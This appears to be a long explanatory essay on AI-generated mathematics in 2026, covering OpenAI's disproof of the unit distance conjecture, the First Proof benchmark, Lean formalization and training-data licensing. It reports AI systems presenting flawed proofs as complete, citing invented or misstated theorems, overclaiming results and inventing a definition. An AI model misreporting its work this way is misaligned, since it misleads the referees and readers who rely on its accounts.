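This was a far more important problem than the others. In 1982 Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and he later offered $500. In April 2026 Bloom included it in a list of his top ten Erdős problems, partly to correct the impression that all Erdős problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a few of the ten eventually, but not within a month.

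### How the proof works

Nine mathematicians who do not work for OpenAI published a shorter version of the proof, with their comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Their version starts from Erdős's construction and changes the kind of number it uses.

Each point of a square grid corresponds to a Gaussian integer, a number *a* + *b*i where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Its distance from zero is √(*a*² + *b*²). Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and the signs and order of the numbers can change, every grid point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into 1, so *n* points give about 8*n* pairs at distance 1 instead of 2*n*.

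The number 65 works well because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each product gives numbers of length √65, such as 4 + 7i and 8 − i. Each further prime that splits in this way doubles the number of choices but also makes the distance longer, so the grid must grow to fit it. This trade-off produces Erdős's bound.

Adding the roots of a polynomial to the fractions gives a system of numbers called a number field. The Gaussian integers are the whole numbers of a field of degree 2, in which it takes two fractions to specify each element. The new proof uses fields of degree 2*f* and lets *f* grow without limit.

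The whole numbers of such a field are hard to use directly, because any small disc in the plane contains infinitely many of them. But each has *f* different positions in the plane, just as √2 and −√2 are both solutions of *x*² = 2. With all *f* positions as coordinates, the numbers form a lattice, a regular grid in a space of *f* complex dimensions. A box in that space contains only finitely many of them. Keeping just one coordinate of each then maps them to different points in the plane.

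The proof needs many numbers of length 1, because two lattice points that differ by such a number end up exactly 1 apart in the plane. Alon and colleagues use CM fields, in which a number that has length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a lattice point therefore moves the point only a short way in every coordinate, so it stays inside the box if it was not too close to the edge.

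Suppose the field contains at least *u*^*f* suitable numbers of length 1. Then the number of points in the box is at most *B*^*f*, and the number of pairs at distance 1 is at least half of *A*^*f*, where *A* and *B* do not depend on *f*. If *A* is larger than *B*, the number of pairs grows like the number of points to the power log *A* / log *B*, a fixed exponent above 1. With *B* = 100 and *A* = 110, for example, the exponent would be about 1.02. For *A* to be larger than *B*, *u* must be greater than 36*v*/π, where *v* measures how skewed the lattice is.

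The search for the numbers of length 1 starts with a prime, such as 101, that splits in the field into *f* pairs of mirror-image factors. There are *k* + 1 ways to divide *k* copies between the two factors in each pair, so there are (*k* + 1)^*f* combinations. These factors are ideals, which multiply like numbers but may not correspond to actual numbers. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, *h*, and two ideals in the same class differ only by a factor that is an actual number.

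By the pigeonhole principle, at least (*k* + 1)^*f* / *h* of the combinations share the same class. Comparing each of these with one fixed combination among them gives an actual number, and dividing that number by its mirror image gives a number of length 1. In the Gaussian case, for example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) is 3/5 + (4/5)i, which has length 1 because 3² + 4² = 5².

This only helps if the number of classes, *h*, does not grow too fast. *h* is at most the discriminant, a measure of a field's complexity, but the discriminant can easily grow fast enough to cancel the gain. The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of fields in which 101 splits completely and whose discriminants stay below *r*^(2*f*) for a fixed *r*.

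A theorem of Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich supplies one. The fields form a tower, and a group describes the tower's symmetries. If the group has *d* generators and at most *d*²/4 relations between them, the group is infinite and so is the tower. Alon and colleagues let only the primes from 2 to 17 contribute to the discriminant, which keeps *r* at 510,510 or less. Their group has 5 generators and at most 6 relations, including the one that forces 101 to split, and 6 is just below the limit of 6.25. Since *r* never changes, they can disprove the conjecture by choosing *k* large enough for *u* to exceed the threshold.

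### What other mathematicians added

The model's own proof was correct but more complicated. It used many primes, each once, and so had to balance the number of primes against the discriminant. Will Sawin of Princeton realised that a single prime was enough. Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower. Sawin then worked out the exponent of 1.014 in a paper about as long as OpenAI's.

Other work followed quickly. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an online discussion of the best exponent that began the day after the announcement. Senger released *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), work he had been stuck on for years, because so many people were suddenly interested. Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, which concerns how sums and products of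 numbers grow.

The nine mathematicians also asked why nobody had found the construction before. Sawin's explanation is that a natural first attempt fails and seems to give no reason to try a sequence of fields. If one replaces the Gaussian integers with the whole numbers of another fixed field and takes larger and larger sets of points, one gets exactly Erdős's bound again, whichever field one chooses. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had looked for a counterexample with varying fields, but he kept their degree bounded. He had thought of letting it grow, but describes this as "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

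Most people had not looked for a counterexample. Bloom says a human would have needed time to spend on the problem, a serious wish to disprove a conjecture Erdős believed, faith in number fields, and enough class field theory to know that the towers exist. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier and asked them to look for one, but nobody had any reason to do so. On her account, the model did work that mathematicians had not organised themselves to do. That is still a considerable achievement, and Tsimerman warns against calling a finished proof obvious after the fact.

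Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious mathematics journals. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to check the proof, called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself, not just as a sign of future progress. Gowers was nevertheless relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, since a proof would probably have required a major new idea. He guessed that an expert would need only a few short hints to find the counterexample. He also expected that progress would continue and that such reasons to play down AI results would soon be harder to find.

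### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI published the proof, the nine mathematicians' companion paper, an abridged version of the model's chain of thought (the text it writes while working), and a chart of how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing. It described the model as a general-purpose reasoning system that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics or directed at this problem. According to Sawin, Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, whose October post had been the careful one, verified the proof.

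The announcement does not name the model, and its text does not give the prompt or the cost. OpenAI had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but did not say how many there were or how often the model failed or produced a false proof. Price had published his full prompt, and DeepMind had given a cost and a success rate in the same month.

A footnote to the companion paper also qualifies the word "autonomously". The model produced the mathematics in one shot, but people at OpenAI then improved the write-up with Codex, the company's coding assistant. The model still found the argument, but the edited text is poor evidence of how clearly the model writes, and unclear writing had been one of the weaknesses of Price's proof.

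Having learned from its October claim, OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access and published their reactions, as Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) noted. Bloom, who had exposed the October claim, was one of them. OpenAI chose these readers itself, and one of them, Tsimerman, announced in July that he was leaving academia to join the company. But the proof's correctness no longer depends on their word. By June, *Beyond the Library* (2026) had reported a formalization in 14,831 lines of Lean that assumes only two previously published theorems. A separate formalization of about 33,000 lines assumes the same two.

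The text of OpenAI's announcement was more selective than the material that came with it. It quoted Bloom's "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem, but not his next paragraph, in which he expects some specialists to be disappointed because the proof introduces no powerful new geometric tools. OpenAI then said it expected the same abilities to be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine. The working group objects to this kind of inference from a mathematical task to general reasoning. A proof shows that a model can sustain a long mathematical argument, but the announcement offers no evidence from medicine that it can do the same there.

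### Ochigame's complaints and Gowers's reply

When the declaration came out, Rodrigo Ochigame said that results such as this one raised deep worries about closed access, poor attribution of related ideas, and a lack of transparency about methods and resources. He did not claim that the proof was wrong, so its correctness does not answer his concerns, though it does make some of them weaker than others.

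Attribution is the strongest of them. Wood writes that closely related ideas already appear in the literature and that the model's paper did not cite them properly. The pigeonhole argument resembles one by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, who later helped to organise the Leiden workshop. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already shown how to build infinite towers in which chosen primes split. If a human author had left out such works, Wood says, colleagues would assume that the author did not know them, but they cannot assume this of a model that is in some sense familiar with all the previous work. Wang thinks the chain of thought probably shows that the model used the towers paper, and he asks whether the three mathematicians ever expected a company to derive headlines from it.

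The companion paper filled these gaps on the day of the announcement. The declaration calls for this work when tools fail to cite their sources, though here outside experts did it for OpenAI. They also identified exactly what was new, which was letting the degree of the field grow without limit in this kind of count. OpenAI's announcement mentions that algebraic number theorists knew the tools well, but it does not name the people whose arguments come closest to the new ones.

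The complaint about closed access is harder to assess because OpenAI made two claims. Anyone with the right training can verify the first, that the conjecture is false, without the model. The second was that a general-purpose model had found the proof without human help. Outsiders can read the chain of thought, as Arul Shankar of the University of Toronto did. He found that most of it consisted of attempts to build a counterexample, and that the model worked quite methodically once it had the crucial idea. But outsiders cannot rerun the model to see how reliably it succeeds or how much the prompt contributed. Jim Portegies made a similar point about AI proofs in general, telling Scientific American that "we retreat behind closed doors" because of commercial interests.

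Ochigame is right that information about methods and resources is missing. It matters most to people who want to judge the technology. A model that solves one famous problem after failing at ten is very different from one that does so after failing at a thousand. Wood also warns that the announcement leaves out all the times AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. A mathematician who only wants to use the theorem does not need these figures.

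Gowers, in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, grants that premature publicity can be a problem but considers it less serious than some of the others. He says that when companies overhype a result, many people publicly and rightly point it out. In October 2025, for example, Bloom publicly contradicted Weil and the post came down, and on Christmas Day someone found the 1977 paper within hours. The more careful announcement of May 2026 suggests that embarrassment can also make a company more cautious, at least for a while. OpenAI had another chance to show such caution when it announced ten more results on 1 August.

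Public criticism is not always so precise. In June, Tangermann still wrote in *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to “Believe the Hype” About AI* that Price had been "claiming" to have solved his problem with ChatGPT and that OpenAI "claimed" to have disproved the unit distance conjecture. By then mathematicians had checked and published both proofs. Readers who had learned to distrust such news after the October announcement would have been misled about the one in May.

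Gowers's reply also depends on somebody having the information to object. Bloom could refute Weil in a few sentences because he ran the list and knew what "open" meant on it. Nobody outside OpenAI has the information to refute a claim about how many problems the model failed on or how much it cost to solve this one.

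## First Proof and the checking of AI-written proofs

The first threat in the Leiden Declaration is plausible but unreliable proofs. This threat is hard to assess from announcements about famous problems, because companies publish their successes and outsiders rarely see the failures. A better test needs questions whose answers were unavailable to any model, and experts who examine every solution. A group of mathematicians started such a test, First Proof, in February 2026 and had run it three times by October.

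### The first batch

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their research, in fields ranging from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. The eleven authors had already answered each question with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but had never posted the proofs online or presented them in a talk. Most of the questions came from lemmas, smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger theorem. The team uploaded encrypted answers and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system.

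In the team's own trials, the best public models proved two of the ten, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Volunteers who connected several models to check each other's work proved only one more. OpenAI, with an internal model, and Google DeepMind, with an agent called Aletheia, did much better. OpenAI at first considered six of its ten proofs likely to be correct. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) no longer counts the answer to question 2 among them, after the official commentary and other people's analysis went against it. Aletheia seemed to have solved six, though experts disagreed about one. Together, the two systems at least partly solved eight.

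These counts are rough. At this stage First Proof had no funding and no grading scheme, only a message board where mathematicians discussed the solutions. The organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard's account of the project. They also could not always tell how much the models had done alone. Kolda, who helped run the project, describes it in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* as a test of whether AI systems can solve research problems on their own. But OpenAI's staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after hearing from experts, and picked the best of several attempts.

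Daniel Litt told Scientific American that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". They would cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, said that no human who knew what all the words meant would make such mistakes.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an AI checker on one of Aletheia's answers to question 7. The answer consisted of two proofs. The paper reports that the first contained a well-concealed fatal error and that the second depended on the first. The answer was also hard to check because specialists in this area take for granted that the groups in the question are linear, meaning roughly that one can write their elements as matrices. A checker that does not know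 this convention is likely to report the missing assumption as the flaw. It would then reject the answer for the wrong reason, and might also reject a correct proof.

### The second batch

For the next round, the organisers ran all the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) reports that they gave ten new questions to four systems, which had 24 hours and no human help. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and have it check its own work. Academics at ETH Zurich and Aarhus built one of these, ProofCouncil, and academics at UCLA and Princeton built the other two. The organisers had already tested the questions on slightly weaker models, which solved none of the final ten, so the results are better evidence about questions that are hard for AI than about everyday lemmas.

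Thirty specialists met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June 2026 to grade the solutions. At least two of them reported on each solution, without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. They could call a mathematical gap minor only if they would trust a competent mathematician to repair it without anyone checking the repair. They could not fail a correct solution for poor writing or missing citations.

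The referees passed 17 of the 39 solutions and judged five of those essentially flawless. They asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19. ProofCouncil passed on six questions, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness on five each, and the Princeton harness, which had technical faults, on one. Seven of the ten questions had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil's answer to a question about randomly disturbed heat flow impressed the referees because it took a new route and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human authors had.

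More than half of the solutions therefore failed, which supports the declaration's claim that current techniques were unreliable. At least five of the 22 included a statement that they were incomplete, so nobody would have mistaken them for finished proofs. The others were more likely to mislead readers. The referees noticed that AI solutions often handled routine steps in great detail and then passed quickly over the hardest one.

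Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov's question about coin tosses is a good example. Some non-negative weights add up to 1, and each weight has its own biased coin, which lands heads with probability *p*. The coins are tossed, and the weights whose coins land heads are added up. Milojević and Sudakov asked for which *p* the chance that this total is at least *p* is itself at least *p*, whatever the weights. The value 0.4 is not one of them, because with three equal weights the total reaches 0.4 only if two or more coins land heads, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4.

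Milojević and Sudakov suspected that the inequality holds for every *p* up to 1/3, but they could prove it only for *p* up to 10^−46. They thought that proving it for the full range might be as hard as proving a conjecture that had resisted serious attempts for almost 40 years. ChatGPT claimed to prove the full range, but its proof relied on two lemmas that did not appear in the published papers it cited for them. One of the lemmas would imply a version of another open conjecture. ProofCouncil's solution passed, though it proved the inequality only for certain fractions, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. A reader who did not look up the references would have thought ChatGPT's incorrect solution was better.

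In at least seven of the 22 failed solutions, the referees found a false or irrelevant citation at a decisive point. For a problem by Larry Guth of MIT, ChatGPT quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to what it had to prove and attributed it to one of Guth's papers, which contains no such statement. In the heat-flow answer, ChatGPT cited a real result but stated that it holds everywhere, when it holds only outside a set of probability zero. The organisers judged that a non-specialist would have had trouble finding this error.

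The specialists did find it, along with the others, so whether the declaration's phrase "difficult to distinguish" applies depends on who is reading and how much time they have. If each referee worked for both days, they spent 60 working days in total, or about a day and a half on each solution, none of which was longer than 12 pages. ChatGPT had needed around 40 minutes and $12 for each.

### The third batch

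After the June results, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* called the models useful but deeply flawed assistants. By October the best systems were much better. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten new questions, up from six in June, when server errors had kept it from answering one. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, for $36. Each question was solved by at least one system. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists ProofCouncil's team, which included two of the declaration's sixteen authors, Johannes Schmitt and David Holmes, as well as Liam Price, who had prompted the solution of Erdős problem 1196.

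The organisers also began subtracting points for wrong answers, so a system could score higher by not answering. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined five of the questions. Three of the five answers it submitted were correct. GPT-6 Astra answered every question and was right slightly more often, so in this small sample, declining questions did not make Siege's remaining answers more trustworthy.

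In his July response to the declaration, Timothy Gowers wrote that reliability worried him less than it had in 2025. The October results support him for the strongest systems. But a harness built on Kimi K3, the only model in the test that anyone can download and run, solved none of the problems. All its submissions contained major errors, and the referees thought it generally weaker than the leading model of December 2025. Journals receive papers written with all kinds of systems, and a referee who doesn't know which one was used can't tell how suspicious to be. As systems improve, the remaining errors also become easier to miss, because people check less carefully when nine proofs out of ten are right.

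### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant such as Lean would have stopped most of the false citations, because it does not accept a citation in place of a proof. ChatGPT's answer to Guth's problem, for example, relied on a theorem it had invented, and formalizing the answer would have required a proof of that theorem.

Authors can still add an unproved statement as an extra axiom, or leave a gap that Lean marks with a warning. Readers can find both quickly, because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Some authors make such assumptions openly. The formalizations of the unit distance proof, for example, assume two published theorems without proving them. Errors in Lean's kernel are harder to spot, but de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, notes that users can export proofs and check them independently. A false proof would then pass only if every checker had a fault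 that let it through.

None of this guarantees that the formal statement means what its author intended. In 1948 Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number *n* from 2 upwards there are positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* with

4/*n* = 1/*x* + 1/*y* + 1/*z*.

For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Suppose someone types the general equation, 4/*n* = 1/*x* + 1/*y* + 1/*z*, into Lean and declares all four letters to be natural numbers, Lean's type for 0, 1, 2 and so on. The equation looks the same as it does on paper, but Lean drops the remainder when it divides one natural number by another, so 4/5 and 1/2 both become 0. For every *n* above 4, choosing *x* = *y* = *z* = 2 turns the equation into 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. For *n* = 3 or 4, the choice 1, 2, 2 gives 1 = 1 + 0 + 0, and for *n* = 2, the choice 1, 1, 2 gives 2 = 1 + 1 + 0.

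Lean would correctly accept this proof because the formal statement is true, but that statement isn't the conjecture. The author should have specified that the numbers be treated as fractions before dividing them. The working group warned about this problem of translation, which arises here even with division, a concept everyone learns at school. Research mathematics uses definitions that run to several pages and that only a few dozen people know well.

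AI makes such mistakes more likely to go unnoticed. A mistranslated statement is often much easier to prove than the real one. A mathematician who proved a famous conjecture in three lines would suspect the statement, but an AI system that searches for any proof Lean will accept has no such reason to stop. These errors occur in practice. An appendix to *h1* (2026), which describes an automated theorem prover, corrects formal statements of open problems.

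Lean might not have caught one of the errors in First Proof. In June the Princeton harness had to prove that certain algebras are "properly proximal". It invented a wrong definition of this term and cited in support a paper older than the general definition. If it had written the invented definition in Lean and reasoned correctly from it, Lean would have certified the result, and only someone who knew the real definition could have spotted the mistake.

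Someone has to do this comparison for every formalized theorem. OpenAI released hundreds of papers in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November the Xena Project wrote that nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-written code requires. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three papers over a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, which is some evidence in favour of formalizing.

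### Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest formalization so far concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement is hard to mistranslate. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to check. Kevin Buzzard launched a project in 2024 to formalize a proof in Lean and expected it to take several years.

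On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had finished first. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, had started the experiment only to see whether Claude could make progress.

Buzzard called the result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". Claude translated an existing proof into Lean rather than discovering a new one. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard explains that Claude followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, whereas his own project uses a more modern proof. Claude also had to formalize deep supporting theory, including work by Jean-Marc Fontaine and Barry Mazur. The theorem was the last on a list of 100 formalization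 challenges that mathematicians had been working through for 20 years.

To trust the result, a reader needs to compare one short formal sentence with Fermat's claim and check which axioms the proof uses. If Claude had defined an advanced concept wrongly within the proof, the final theorem would still be true, because Lean has checked every step of the reasoning that leads to it. The mistake would affect only people who later used that definition for something else.

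Such reuse is a serious concern because there is so much code. Ullrich (2026) counted 60,475 files in Anthropic's proof, compared with 8,312 in Mathlib, where mathematicians review new code before adding it. In October, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) responded to calls for AI to formalize the whole subject as fast as possible. The seven specialists who wrote it like the idea in principle, but warn that a badly run effort would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage.

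### Proofs that nobody can read

No one will read 13 million lines of Lean, but anyone who wants to know why Fermat's Last Theorem is true can still read Wiles's proof. If a machine finds and writes a proof by itself, there may be no human version to read. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* (2026) describes computer-generated Lean proofs about semigroups, which are sets with a multiplication that obeys the associative law. Among 445 semigroups with a proof of their own, the median proof was 334 lines long, which a person can read. The longest was 333,557 lines and took more than a day to build on a single processor core.

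Such a text provides certainty without understanding. An earlier example is a theorem of Peter Scholze's that he had doubts about, which a team led by Johan Commelin formalized. According to Lean (2026), a set of slides on the website of the proof assistant Lean, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Still, people learned something about the argument by working through the formalization by hand. If an AI system does all the formalizing, nobody learns from the process, and a mathematician must extract the ideas separately.

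Even short AI proofs can lack clear explanations. In June, two systems gave correct solutions to a question about lattices. One referee wrote that ChatGPT's solution followed the same strategy as the human proof, "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Another found the UCLA solution hard to check line by line because its technical steps were tangled and unmotivated. In October, a third of ProofCouncil's answers still had negative average scores for exposition.

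### The load on reviewers

First Proof could recruit 30 referees because it was a special event that offered participants travel, company and modest research funding. An ordinary journal usually asks one or two people to read a paper in their spare time. At the Leiden workshop, editors had already described receiving many supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Litt warned after the first batch that the profession was not adapting to what was coming.

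In October 2026 arXiv limited submitters to two papers a month. This slows down people who generate papers in bulk, but also a careful mathematician with three good results. It does little to help referees, because authors can still submit to journals without posting on arXiv. Companies can also publish on their own sites, as OpenAI did with its October papers.

Better models could even increase the work of checking proofs, because an editor can reject an obviously bad paper in minutes but needs a referee for one that is probably right.

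### The declaration's remedies

The declaration responds to unreliable proofs mainly by recommending that mathematical organisations "Maintain standards of rigor". Their policies should hold automated results to standards that address the risks of the techniques used to produce them. The working group suggests human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification when appropriate, cross-checks between theory and computation, and external review before submission. The declaration also asks individual authors to make reviewing easier by providing precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs.

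Requiring a human description would address the weakness that First Proof's referees saw most often. To explain the central argument of ChatGPT's answer to Guth's problem, an author would have had to say that everything follows from one theorem in Guth's paper, and would probably have looked up that theorem. The requirement also gives the work to the person who wants to publish, who can do it before anyone else spends a day on the paper. It is harder to meet for authors like Price, who needed experts to explain the proof he had obtained. A person could describe how the program behind the longest semigroup proof works, but could hardly describe the argument itself.

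Requiring precise references is easy and would have exposed several of the June failures. An exact theorem number lets a referee check a citation in minutes. But the organisers found many citation errors despite the harnesses' reference checks, so authors can't leave this to the software. By October, referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

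Cross-checks can be simple. In June the Princeton harness began its answer to Guth's problem with two false inequalities. A referee refuted them by scaling every length by a factor *c*, which multiplied one side by *c*^4 and the other by *c*^5. An author could also have refuted them by testing a few numbers.

Formal verification has become much more practical since the working group wrote "where feasible and appropriate". When the declaration came out in June, Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem still had years to go. Three months later, a model completed a formalization in 11 days. Journals could now reasonably expect formal proofs for many AI-generated results, at least in areas where Mathlib already has the definitions. They would still need a specialist to read the statement, and authors without access to a strong model would need help with the cost. Journals could usefully ask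 authors to submit the formal statement and its definitions separately from the proof, with a plain-language explanation, so the referee can concentrate on the part Lean can't check.

External review before submission is the hardest of the four to scale, because it relies on the same specialists who would later referee the paper. It works for a result like the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which experts were eager to read. An author with an AI-written lemma in an obscure field would struggle to find a reviewer, and if journals required every author to find one, the delay would only move from after submission to before it.

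## Published mathematics as training data

The second threat in the Leiden Declaration concerns the material that AI systems learn from, and the false citations that First Proof's referees found are relevant to it. The working group complains of missing citations, licences written without AI in mind, and violated copyright. The evidence is stronger for some of these complaints than for others, and it differs between arXiv and Mathlib, the two large public collections of mathematics that developers use.

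### Papers on arXiv

arXiv holds over three million papers from mathematics, physics, computer science and other fields. The author or publisher keeps the copyright, and the author picks one of six licences on submission. The most generous, CC0, gives up all rights. CC BY lets anyone copy and adapt the paper, even for profit, as long as they credit the author, and CC BY-SA adds that adaptations must carry the same licence. Two more forbid commercial use. The last, arXiv's own licence, lets arXiv distribute the paper but gives nobody else the right to reuse it. According to *Reuse Requests*, one of arXiv's help pages, the "overwhelming majority" of papers carry this last licence, and anyone who wants to reuse one must ask the author.

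The papers are much easier to obtain. arXiv supplies them in bulk through Amazon's cloud storage, as PDFs and as the LaTeX files used to typeset them. According to *Bulk Access Overview*, commercial projects don't have to sign an agreement, but arXiv encourages those that profit to become sponsors. Authors permit users to make other uses of a paper that are consistent with arXiv's services and objectives. An AI developer could rely on this permission, since arXiv supports running programs on its collection. But the examples arXiv gives are tools for finding and using articles, and none of them writes new ones.

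Some developers openly describe their use of arXiv. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents a model for mathematics and web search, lists LaTeX papers from arXiv among the training data. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026), Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance describe preparing 1.8 million arXiv papers as training data. They kept the sections word for word and had a language model add an imagined plan and notes, so that a model trained on the result would learn how people write papers. They filtered the papers for length, structure, duplication and quality. Since 1.8 million is more than half of arXiv's papers, most of them must have carried arXiv's restrictive licence.

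Xu and colleagues also removed reference lists, acknowledgements and citation markers so that the text would refer less to material the model would not see. A model trained on many such papers could learn to use a known result without mentioning whose it is, except where the author named someone in the sentence itself. This is a plausible source of missing citations, but Xu and colleagues did not test for it, and other developers may prepare papers differently.

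Developers could respect the licences if they wished. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a training collection whose arXiv papers are all CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0. Sorting by licence is hard on the ordinary web. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) explains that a program can find a CC BY notice on a web page but can't determine whether it covers the article or only a photograph in it. arXiv avoids this problem by recording a machine-readable licence for each version of each paper.

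### Mathlib

Mathlib contains 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions by 770 contributors, according to *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026). Its licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change and sell the code, including in closed products. People who pass on copies must include the licence and keep the copyright notices, but they don't have to publish what they build.

Google DeepMind used Mathlib to train AlphaProof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) that they extracted about 300,000 pairs from Mathlib's human-written proofs. Each pair consists of the state of an unfinished proof and the command its author entered next. For example, if the goal is to show that two statements are equivalent, the next command might split it into two implications. AlphaProof learned from these pairs to imitate experts,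 then practised on about 80 million formal problems.

The complaint about licences is much weaker for Mathlib than for arXiv. The choice of the Apache licence dates from about 2017, but contributors later discussed it again with AI companies specifically in mind. Kurkiewicz (2023), in *License choice for mathlib 4*, asked whether they would be comfortable if a company such as Google or OpenAI built a private collection of theorems on top of Mathlib. Mario Carneiro, a contributor, replied that the licence deliberately allowed such uses, and that Microsoft and later Amazon had more or less required this in order to support the project. Carneiro would have preferred to impose no conditions at all, because mathematics should be "free in the most literal sense". Another contributor very much hoped that companies would build such collections. Eric Wieser, who also took part in the discussion, co-wrote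 the AlphaProof paper.

A few people in an online discussion can't speak for 770 contributors, and not all of them agreed. Johan Commelin worried that a company might build closed software on Mathlib and then charge universities and students for it. By 2026 he was among the Leiden workshop's organisers calling for stricter licences. Wieser had pointed out in 2023 that the community could change the licence and leave such a company with an old version. That might deter a company whose product has to keep up with Mathlib, but it would do little to limit AI training, because developers already have hundreds of thousands of theorems under the old terms.

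### How well the claims hold up

Missing citations are the best documented of the three problems, because experts found inadequate citations in both OpenAI's unit distance paper and the First Proof solutions. It is harder to show that a model took an argument from a particular paper. For example, GPT-5 may have learned Noga Alon's proof about error-correcting codes in training or found it independently, and an outsider would need access to the training data to begin to work out which.

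Companies with closed models rarely disclose their training data. Rodrigo Ochigame told The New York Times that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the training data behind the unit distance proof (reproduced in Simanaitis, 2026). Baack and colleagues write that companies used to be more open, and that the threat of copyright lawsuits is a common explanation for the change. If that explanation is right, the lawsuits have made it harder for other authors to learn whether a company used their work. The claim about licences is therefore well supported for developers who describe their data, and likely but unproven for the rest.

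The evidence of outright copyright violation comes mainly from books, and from a lawsuit that had nothing to do with mathematics.

### The law at the end of 2026

US copyright law protects a paper's wording but not its theorems or method of proof, because it excludes ideas and discoveries. Copyright allows anyone to restate a theorem in their own words and use it in a new proof without naming its discoverer. Leaving the name out of a model's output therefore breaks an academic norm but does not infringe the author's copyright. Carneiro drew the same distinction in the Mathlib discussion, noting that passing off even public-domain work as one's own is plagiarism. Carneiro found it "kind of terrifying" to imagine mathematicians having to check a theorem's licence before using it.

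Training raises a copyright question because a developer has to copy the full text. In the United States, the answer depends on whether the copying is fair use, which judges decide by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Mathematical papers get less protection than novels because they are factual. The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) summarizes the main decisions.

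Two California judges ruled in favour of AI companies in June 2025. One of them, William Alsup, held in a case against Anthropic that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Under his reasoning, training on a mathematical preprint lawfully downloaded from arXiv would probably be fair use, but a developer who took the journal version of the same paper from a pirate site and kept it would be in a much worse position.

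Two days later Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown enough harm to the market for their books. But he thought that such training would often be illegal, mainly because models could flood the market with competing works. This reasoning could help a mathematician whose calculus textbook may sell fewer copies when students ask a chatbot instead, but it offers little to one whose preprints anyone can read for free.

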